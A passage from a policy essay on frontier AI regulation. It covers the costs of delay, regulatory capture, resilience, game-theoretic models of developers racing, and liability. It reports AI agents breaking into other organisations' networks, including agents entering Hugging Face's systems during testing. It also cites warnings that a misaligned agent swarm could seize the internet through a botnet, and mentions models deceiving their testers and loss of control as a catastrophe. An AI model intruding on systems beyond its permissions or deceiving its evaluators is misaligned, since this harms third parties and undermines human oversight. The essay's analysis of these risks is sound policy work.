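Supporters of market incentives reply that harm to outsiders can still drive away a developer's customers. A bank that reads about AI agents breaking into someone else's network will worry about its own. This incentive depends on the public learning of the harm and knowing whose model was involved. It works poorly against deliberate misuse, because customers who intend harm would prefer a model with fewer safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that criminals and state-sponsored groups had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens, as Barrett (2026) notes in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*

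### The victims of delay

Safety rules can also cause deaths if they delay something useful. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology industry group, writes in *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (*Washington Examiner*, 2026) that AI is compressing years of drug discovery into months and helping doctors detect cancer earlier. If a rule delays a treatment by a year, people who die waiting for it are as much victims of policy as people who die in accidents that a rule would have prevented.

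Officials may give too little weight to people who die because a product was delayed. When a regulator approves a product that kills people, their families know whom to blame, but hardly anyone can identify the people a delayed product would have saved. A regulator that wants to avoid scandal will therefore tend to be too slow, even if its staff are honest and competent.

The strength of the argument depends on what a rule would delay and for how long. Suppose a new model would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, and a safety review delays it by three months. The delay would lead to 25,000 deaths that the treatments would have prevented. The review would still save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, by more than 1 in 32,000.

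Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, and estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits that a restriction would prevent, either. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that would be useful, or at least harmless, whichever forecast proves right. They are right that the 1 in 32,000 figure should not decide the matter. But a government that allows a release is also gambling, and it has no better numbers to show that the risk is small enough.

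Most benefits of AI do not depend on having the latest model immediately. A hospital can keep using its existing diagnostic software while someone tests a new frontier model, and a 30-day test delays the new model's benefits by at most 30 days. The argument that regulation delays benefits is much stronger against a review that takes years, or against rules that cover every small developer of medical software. A long pause in training would also cause a much larger loss, which its supporters would have to justify.

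Delay can also reduce safety if it keeps AI from the people who defend computer networks. Defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws in their own software before an attacker discovers them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Google, which has added language models to its tools for testing open-source programs. They expect finding flaws with AI to favor defenders in general. They also fear that restrictions would mainly deprive defenders of these tools, since a determined attacker could train its own model.

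The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) disagrees, arguing that Mythos helped attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to install repairs on every machine, which can take months in a hospital or a power company. Both views could be right at different times if attackers gain at first and defenders catch up after repairing the most important software. In that case, giving defenders a model some weeks before everyone else, as Anthropic tried to do, would help. But this restricts release, and it improves defense only if other developers of equally capable models do the same.

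### Who benefits from the rules

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees because they care much more about its decisions than anyone else does. If a rule costs 100 million consumers a dollar each and is worth $100 million to an industry, the industry will hire lobbyists to get it, and few consumers will notice. Companies particularly like rules that keep out competitors. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator of the time, had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

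AI rules could favor large companies even if nobody intended it. If compliance costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, and a start-up with $50 million spends 20 percent. Fewer companies would then produce the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would itself be dangerous, because a flaw in one model could affect every product that relies on it. They compare this risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when most of the world's computers ran the same software.

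AI executives who ask for regulation may also be acting out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for slower development. A common limit on speed can protect whoever is in the lead. Karpf concludes that if executives stand to gain from the limits they propose, other people should set them, whereas a libertarian would see the same conflict of interest as a reason not to impose limits.

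Industry can capture light-touch regulation too. The White House's secret testing framework is voluntary, yet a few large companies had privileged access to the people who designed it. Stigler's theory also predicts that an industry will lobby for whichever policy is most profitable, which is sometimes to have no rules.

Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small developers by regulating only the largest ones, as California does. Stigler's followers would expect lobbyists to target the threshold, and they might succeed. Still, journalists and courts could monitor a published threshold more easily than a private understanding between officials and a few companies. Fear of capture is a reason to prefer simple, public rules with few exceptions, and several regulators instead of one, but it does not by itself show that having no rules is better.

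### The danger of state control

Some opponents of AI regulation fear governments more than AI. A government that decides who may train powerful models can reward its friends, punish its critics, and keep the best surveillance tools for itself. A company can be reckless or greedy, but it has no police force, and its customers can usually leave.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument from a less libertarian starting point. They write that treating AI as a potential superintelligence calls for a few trusted organizations to control it. They worry more about people using AI to gain power over others, and their remedy is to keep power dispersed. They also predict that restrictions would become more intrusive over time, because as training gets cheaper, more people can do it and the government has to watch more of them to enforce the same limit.

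Restricting AI development also raises a question of legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count the danger of superintelligence as one such belief. Spending public money on better defenses avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

This principle is hard to apply to harm that falls on others. Many of the people a careless developer endangers also have reasonable objections, and nobody has asked for their consent. The disagreement over the facts has also narrowed since the essay appeared. Now that agents from several leading developers have broken into other organizations' systems, the case for a rule against such break-ins no longer depends on a belief about superintelligence, although the case for a ban on training large models still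 does.

The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic suggests that the fear of abuse is realistic, but the Pentagon did this without any law on frontier AI. Officials can already put pressure on a developer through their power to award contracts, grant early access and declare a company a security risk. A statute might limit that pressure by defining what officials may demand and letting developers appeal to a court.

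Concentrated private power is also a problem. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, writes that curbing the technology industry's power was high on voters' minds in the midterms. People who fear concentrated power should be uneasy about six executives deciding how safe AI has to be, even if they would be more uneasy about one president deciding it. The argument against state control is most convincing when applied to licensing by a politically appointed official, and weak when applied to an independent audit with public results.

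### Dealing with harm as it appears

Supporters of light-touch regulation still need a plan for when things go wrong, and they usually rely on existing law and resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor take the concept of resilience from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens and define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient society prepares in general ways, notices trouble quickly and limits the damage, rather than trying to foresee everything.

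The Flash Crash of 2010 is a small example. American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators had not predicted the crash, but they responded with new circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far. These made another crash less likely to escalate.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defenses to be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for advertising or fraud, so it cannot reliably refuse to help fraudsters. Email filters and secure browsers protect people whether a human or a machine wrote the message. Against biological weapons, they recommend controls on dangerous materials and equipment. The same defenses would offer some protection against an AI system acting on its own. They also recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and duties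 to report accidents, some of which require new laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be enough time for all this because organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, hospitals tried a sepsis-prediction tool from the software company Epic that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. After failures like this, other hospitals are more careful. An AI system would have to work reliably in many minor jobs before anyone gave it control of something important, and a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail long before then.

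Slow adoption protects an organization from the AI it uses, but not from AI that somebody else is testing. In the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July without any customer having to adopt them first, and Hugging Face's own caution about using AI could not have prevented it.

The incident was survivable and the industry responded to it, so a supporter of resilience can count it as a lesson learned with moderate harm. But according to Downes's commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei is an executive with a policy to promote, and the deadline for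 his prediction has not arrived. Even so, learning from failure requires that the first serious failure be small enough to recover from and come early enough to prepare for the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They regard models that deceive their testers as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect deception. They are confident because they believe AI will not be much more capable than people assisted by AI. They offered two predictions that could prove this belief wrong: AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, singled out both predictions.

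The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss experiments in which an AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. Many people give to charity willingly, so success in these experiments would not show that AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

The deeper disagreement is over how fast AI will improve. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario "AI 2027", predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop and soon become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about its limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually. Resilience works well if they are right, because institutions have time to learn from each failure. If capability rises much faster than institutions can adapt, preparations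 based on the last accident may be useless in the next.

The two groups nevertheless agree on some policies. Their joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), supports transparency for developers, independent audits and a government able to track what developers are doing. It also opposes letting AI control critical systems autonomously or improve itself without monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said in their original essay that safety regulation should fill the gaps where market incentives are too weak. Two months before the joint statement, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they added that resilience is also important for diffuse harms, which they felt they had not made clear enough. People who cite them against all regulation of frontier developers overstate their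 position.

Cryptography is now a live test of resilience. In early December 2026, after new advances in breaking codes, the US government and eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare also considered the news a big deal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had already published standards for the replacement, so defenders did not have to start from nothing. Resilience calls for this kind of preparation, but it took a public body years, and many organizations still have to install the new encryption before attackers can exploit the old codes.

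### What supporters would enact now

The new Congress has made "no rules at all" hard to defend. Several winning candidates ran on data center moratoriums, and Marwick notes that Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded to the elections by proposing a compromise. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) expects members to want heavy-handed rules, but points out that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers a light touch. Londoño sees this as an opportunity for light-touch legislation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

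It is notable for a libertarian institute to welcome even a modest federal law. The position is also practical, because if Congress passes nothing, states will keep writing their own rules, and a later president might sign something much stricter.

In April, O'Bagy had outlined what a law acceptable to the industry might contain. Safeguards would increase with risk, so a program for drafting emails would face fewer demands than one that affects national security. Developers of the most advanced models would have security plans and explain how they assess their models' capabilities. Congress would set the principles and NIST would develop the tests and standards, because legislators cannot write technical requirements fast enough. Companies would also document how they train, evaluate and monitor advanced systems, without revealing trade secrets or model parameters.

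These proposals address the knowledge problem by leaving technical detail to specialists who can revise it and by making developers share some of what they know. They would also give customers better information about which models are safe, strengthening the incentives in Tsoy's model. But O'Bagy proposes no penalty for a developer that ignores its own plan, and gives nobody the power to stop a release after a bad test result, so that decision would stay with the developer.

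O'Bagy also wants the law to focus on how people use AI, and regulators in fields like health care and transportation to adapt the rules to their sectors. That makes sense for most AI products, because their risks depend on where people use them. But it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because their developer was still testing them and nobody was using them in any sector yet. How carefully the developer tests its agents depends partly on how close behind its rivals are.

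## The case that competition makes AI systems less safe

Researchers have studied how competition affects a developer's caution by building mathematical models of a race. In these models, a company gains by finishing first but loses if anyone causes a catastrophe. The models are useful for working out when companies that fear a catastrophe will risk one anyway, and what would change their minds. They can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is, because researchers have to assume a level of danger to build them.

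### Giving up safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

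c − s

wins the race. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions. This gains the team little when *μ* is large, because skill then usually decides the race, but when *μ* is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

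The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, and one of them thinks about lowering its own by a tiny amount. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. On the other hand, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

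s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team in a crowded race probably wasn't going to win by being careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
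| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model of the race, information about capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak drops precautions to make up for it, and a leader does the same when it sees a rival close behind. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too, but a larger field can be safer if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. The winner is then more likely to be a highly skilled team that had no need to take risks.

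This model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and never win it customers. Competition made the chatbots of Tsoy's travel agencies safer, but those agencies faced the opposite incentives. Their accidents raised their own costs, and finishing first earned them nothing. Real developers probably face both kinds of incentive. Which is stronger should depend on whether a failure is one that customers would notice before the race ends.

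The teams also choose only once, so they cannot react to each other. Other economists have since reversed the result about information by letting companies respond to what they see.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more recent model to estimate how much competition speeds up development. It compares three racing developers with the same three under a common rule, a single limit on development that applies to every competitor at once.

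The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power goes to capability research, which makes its models stronger. Safety research gets 5 percent, and customers use the rest.

If the developers spend 50 percent on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving that share to 25 percent extends the period to only 22 months. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage.

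In this model, a catastrophe is a disastrous failure of an AI system or a loss of control. Some of the danger comes from just having a powerful model, and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

Delay therefore has two opposite effects. Developers reach each stage with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months with dangerous models. To compare the effects, Gan adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole takeoff period. If the total is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is

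P = 1 − e^(−H),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The "value of a month", *V*, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces *H*. When developers spend half their computing power on capability research, *V* is 0.083, or 8.3 percent. If the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, a month's delay by all three developers would bring it down to about 73 percent.

A month of delay does not always have positive value. If safety research taught people nothing, delay would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous models, and in Gan's calibration developers would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage. If researchers need to study stronger models before they can make them safe, early delay is less valuable.

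### When a racing developer will wait

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one developer wipes out the business of all of them. If no catastrophe happens, every developer keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth *Π*, which represents commercial leadership. Four numbers then determine whether a developer will accept a delay:

- *N* is the number of developers, which is 3.
- *r* is the discount rate, the cost of receiving money a month later. Gan uses 0.25 percent a month.
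- *κ* is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of a year multiplies them by about 2.5.
- *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to earn, Π / (Π + NB). Gan sets it at 0.5.

Now suppose the developers are level and one of them considers waiting a month while its rivals carry on.

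1. The wait reduces the danger from that developer's own models. This is only a third of the industry's danger, so the total hazard falls by *V/N*.
2. The developer receives its earnings a month later, which costs it *r*.
3. It falls behind in the contest. Its chance of winning the prize drops by κ(N − 1)/N², or about 1.7 percentage points. As a share of its expected earnings, that loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5 percent.

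The developer waits if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

Under a common rule all three wait together. The hazard falls by the whole of *V*, and nobody loses ground in the contest, because one of the three will win the prize either way. The only cost is the later income, so the month is worth taking if

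V ≥ r,

which is 0.25 percent. A racing developer demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay. If a month would cut the hazard by 5 percent, all three developers would profit by waiting together, yet none of them would wait alone.

Most of the difference comes from the contest, which adds 7.5 percentage points to the requirement. Each developer also ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates, and this externality adds only 0.5 points by itself. But it makes the prize more important, because a developer that counts only a third of the harm gives the prize three times as much weight relative to that harm.

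### How much the race adds

Gan's calculations give the following results. Research cannot take more than 95 percent of computing power, because safety always gets 5 percent.

| Situation | Share spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
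| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, no advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If a developer's computing power keeps doubling every six months, it will be almost 3,000 times as large after 69 months. The 0.06 percent used for research will then be more than the developer's entire supply at the start. The common rule therefore works like a long pause followed by slow progress with far more computing power. A rule that allowed only one year of delay would help much less and still leave nearly an even chance of catastrophe.

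If one developer adopts the 0.06 percent share while the others race, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Most of the drop comes from the danger that developer no longer creates, which alone would lower the probability to about 61 percent. The rest comes from its rivals, which respond by reducing their own research from 50 to 35 percent. One developer holding back achieves about 27 percent of what the same restriction would achieve if it applied to everyone. That is a large benefit from one company's decision, but the company gives up most of its chance of leading the industry.

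Gan finds that when a developer shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the business they would keep anyway, and speed up if it is comparatively small. With Gan's numbers, the two effects exactly cancel.

The model also suggests that either of two changes to developers' incentives would reduce the risk more than one company's restraint, without limiting developers' speed. If each developer had to count all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent. If arriving early brought no advantage but each developer still counted only a third of its hazard, the risk would fall to 12 percent.

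### Why the Accord would not slow the race

Gan applies the model to the Accord, the voluntary pact whose audits cover safety controls but leave speed to each company. Agreeing to an audit does not change any term in Gan's condition, because the company still has a third of the hazard to consider, the same discount rate and the same chance of winning the prize by arriving earlier. Writing the four layers of controls into law would not change this either, because each company could still choose its own speed.

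The audits could also lower the risk by making companies put more effort into safety. Gan tests this by raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The risk under racing falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

Five times as much safety research achieves so little partly because Gan expects dedicated computing power to affect only half of researchers' learning. That half grows with the square root of the share of computing power they get, so a fivefold increase makes them learn only about 1.6 times as fast overall. The developers also respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. If they had kept it at 50 percent, the same safety effort would have reduced the risk to roughly 46 percent.

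This second effect is probably too strong in the model. The developers use 25 percent of their computing power for safety and 75 percent for research, which leaves none for customers. Gan leaves out income from customers, so the developers lose nothing by doing this. A company that needed that income would probably speed up less, and audits would then help more than they do in Gan's figures.

The model also doesn't measure whether an audit finds faults that a company had missed. If an auditor discovers that a test environment is connected to the internet, the company may prevent an accident while losing almost no speed or computing power. Gan's argument is a strong reason to doubt that audits will end the pressure to hurry, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many accidents they will prevent.

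### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan takes two of the calculation's inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers tentative proposals for domestic regulation. Both figures are the judgments of forecasters who are unusually worried about AI. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys did not specifically cover a takeoff at full speed.

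Nobody has measured the contest sensitivity, *κ*, either. Gan assumes that racing developers use half their computing power for capability research, and chooses the value of *κ* that produces this result. The model therefore cannot confirm that competition causes this much research, though it can show that impatience and the externality are insufficient to explain it, given the other assumptions. The results depend heavily on *κ*. If it is halved, developers use 8 percent of their computing power for research and the risk is 49 percent, whereas if it is doubled, they use the maximum of 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent.

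Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75 percent. A common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8 percent, so the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. A racing developer requires about 7 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the common rule does, down from 33 times. The contest also matters less relative to the externality.

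When the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* produces the 50 percent research share, but developers still race. At a risk of 10 percent, for example, the value of a month is 0.63 percent, which is less than the 0.75 percent that three developers would demand even without a prize for speed. Impatience and the externality together would therefore lead them to spend more than half their computing power on research. But 0.63 percent is more than the 0.25 percent a common rule requires, so they would all be better off going somewhat slower together.

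The length of the takeoff period matters less. The results are similar if it lasts 36 months at full speed, but if it lasts only 9, developers race at the maximum speed and face a 77 percent risk. A short takeoff spreads the same danger over fewer months, so each month at a given stage is riskier and developers have more to gain by hurrying through that stage.

Another weakness is that the model's common rule maximizes the developers' profits, and the public has other interests. Gan doesn't count the new medicines and other benefits that a 51-month delay would hold back. At the earlier example's rate of 100,000 lives a year, about 425,000 people would die waiting. Gan also doesn't count the victims of a catastrophe, who would far outnumber those 425,000 if it killed a large part of humanity. A government that accepted Gan's risk figures and expected a catastrophe on that scale would want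 at least as much caution as the common rule provides.

The main result, that competing companies develop AI faster than they would if they chose their pace together, holds as long as delay makes development safer and arriving early wins business from rivals. How much faster is uncertain, and the 6 percent figure should not be taken as a forecast of what a law would achieve.

### Removing the prize by publishing everything

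Gan finds, surprisingly, that complete openness could replace a common rule. If all developers published each discovery about AI capabilities as soon as they made it, they would all be working from the same frontier and would reach the end of the takeoff period together.

This removes the contest, because a developer that works harder helps its rivals as much as itself. It also removes the externality. With three developers, an extra hour of one developer's research has a third of its former effect on both the arrival date and the hazard. The developer compares the whole industry's hazard with its own gain from earlier income, so it waits whenever *V* is at least *r*, as it would under a common rule.

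Openness slows the race because companies invest less in research if competitors can copy the results immediately. This effect is familiar from the economics of invention, and governments grant patents to counter it, but lower investment would be an advantage for someone who wants slower development.

Real releases are far from this ideal. A company usually publishes after a lag and keeps its lead in the meantime. At Gan's value of *κ*, a three-month lag improves its odds against a rival by about 25 percent. Companies also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to rush that work. And foreign developers can read whatever American ones publish, so the domestic race might slow down while a foreign rival catches up.

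Gan's model also omits a danger that many people fear, which is that criminals and terrorists will use AI. It only considers catastrophes caused by AI that its developers fail to control. Publishing every discovery immediately would give criminals and terrorists permanent access to it. Gan's result is more useful as evidence of what drives the race than as a plan for stopping it.

### Racing at a loss

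*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company splits limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are divided among more companies, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of "doom" rises.

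Gan reaches a similar result, but in Gan's model each additional developer brings its own computing power. If each also brings its own danger, developers may each spend a smaller share on research as the field grows. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, published Dziuda's explanation: a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

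Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, and its rivals' race already carries a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company. If it stays out, its expected value is 70 percent of $10 billion, or $7 billion. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32 percent, but if no catastrophe happens, the company has a one in four chance of winning an extra $4 billion, which is worth $1 billion on average. Its expected value is now 68 percent of $11 billion, or about $7.5 billion, so it joins. It would have been better off if nobody had raced, since it would have kept the full $10 billion.

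*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that a shared catastrophe, however large, does not deter companies from racing, because it cancels out of each company's decision. This is true only if the company's own choice barely affects the chance of catastrophe. If joining the race in the example raised that chance to 40 percent, the company's expected value would drop to $6.6 billion and it would stay out. One of the largest disagreements about racing is therefore a factual one about how much danger a single developer can remove by holding back. It may remove quite a lot when there are only three or four developers at the frontier, as in Gan's model, but it will remove less if several others are only weeks behind.

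Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Gan about one company's restraint. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if a company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. But a promise that the company can abandon without penalty may not be convincing.

Their work may also explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on faster development. A rule that binds everyone would relieve each company of the pressure to keep up. Executives who want such a rule may be acting out of self-interest, as critics suspect, but the rule may still benefit the public.

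Other policies are harder to judge. Mergers would reduce the number of competing companies but concentrate power further. In this model, limiting developers' computing power always delays AGI, but whether it reduces the danger depends on the number of companies. Below the critical number, companies with more resources are safer because they can work on safety as well as speed, but above it, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

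### When rivals might slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. Real companies watch each other and change their plans, but a developer in the model cannot slow down on the condition that its rivals do the same. The model may therefore make cooperation look harder than it is.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company is not ahead of safety. Once it is, a disaster may happen at any time and end both companies' profits. The companies can race at top speed or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

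The outcome depends on four rates. A company that develops at top speed increases its own profit at rate *α* and reduces its rival's at rate *β*. Safety advances at a fraction *g* of top speed. In the simplest version, the disaster rate is a constant *λ* whenever the leading company is ahead of safety.

If both companies pace themselves instead of racing, their profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β). When the danger, *λ*, is below this amount, pacing isn't worth the lost growth even if the rival cooperates, so an agreement to pace forever will fail. A company that slows down alone loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. When *λ* is above (1 − g)α, a company would slow down even against a racing rival, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

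In between, both racing and pacing are stable. Each company would prefer that both of them pace, but will race if it expects the other to.

Suppose a company's own development raises its profits by 20 percent a year, its rival's development lowers them by 15 percent, and safety advances at half of top speed. The two thresholds for the disaster rate are then 2.5 and 10 percent a year. At a rate of 2 percent, the companies race. At 5 percent, they might race or slow down, and at 12 percent, they can be expected to slow down when they are level with safety.

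This is the best formal argument for relying on companies' self-interest. It works without altruism or government, as long as companies fear losing their future profits. In the middle range, even a voluntary meeting could help if it persuaded each company that the other would slow down. Faster progress in safety research also helps, because companies then lose less by pacing themselves.

But the lower threshold may be far above what the public would accept. These companies would still race at a disaster rate of 2 percent a year, which makes a disaster within 35 years slightly more likely than not. They count only their own lost profits, though Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if companies also cared about harm to society. To cooperate, the companies must also agree on how dangerous the technology is. If one thinks the rate is 1 percent and the other 12 percent, the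 first has no reason to cooperate. And when safety is already far behind, the leading company may prefer to keep racing to protect its lead.

Cooperation also depends on whether companies can see each other's progress. Developers often use a model internally for some time before releasing it, so a company could appear to be pacing itself while secretly racing ahead. If the secret lasted six months and safety advanced at half of top speed, the company would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives in the middle range only if the delay before a rival can react is short enough.

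Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model could use that knowledge only to decide how many precautions to drop. The newer model gives a different result because a company can also use the knowledge to check that its rival is keeping to a slower pace, and to threaten to speed up if it isn't. The newer model seems closer to the situation of frontier developers, who compete for years and release many systems. The older one might fit a final sprint better, because there would be no time left to respond.

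Fast detection does not always help, even when companies can respond. An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that stopping is permanent and that each company suspects its rival might be reckless and never stop. If the companies trust each other little, they race until disaster strikes. With more trust, they may stop at once or still race. Quick detection can then tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first, since it will lose little time by waiting. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

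Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could make pacing easier by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal research. Rivals would then learn about a secret sprint before it produced a large lead. The Accord's auditors report to a company's own board and would not tell rivals how fast the company is moving.

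## The case for liability, insurance and private auditors in place of a regulator

Racing developers take too much risk partly because they want to arrive first and partly because others bear most of the harm. Some lawyers and economists would address the second cause without creating an AI regulator. The state would decide who pays for harm, or require an independent check, and let developers, insurers and auditors choose the methods. In Gan's racing model, making each developer take into account all the hazard from its own research cut the risk by more than half, even though the race continued.

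### How liability changes a developer's decision

If courts made the developer in the earlier example pay for all of the harm from an accident, rather than 5 percent of it, the developer would run the $20 million test. No official would need to know that the test existed, and the developer could substitute a cheaper precaution that worked equally well. Liability therefore appeals to people who doubt that regulators know enough.

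American law judges most accidents by negligence, so a victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) says that courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry. If every frontier developer skips the same test, it may be hard to prove that any of them was careless. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that American law already applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, and argues that it should apply to frontier AI too.

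Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability is more than the "gap-filler" until the government regulates that other legal scholars see. His reason is that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. A court can also award damages for an accident that nobody foresaw, and that a regulator therefore could not have written a rule about.

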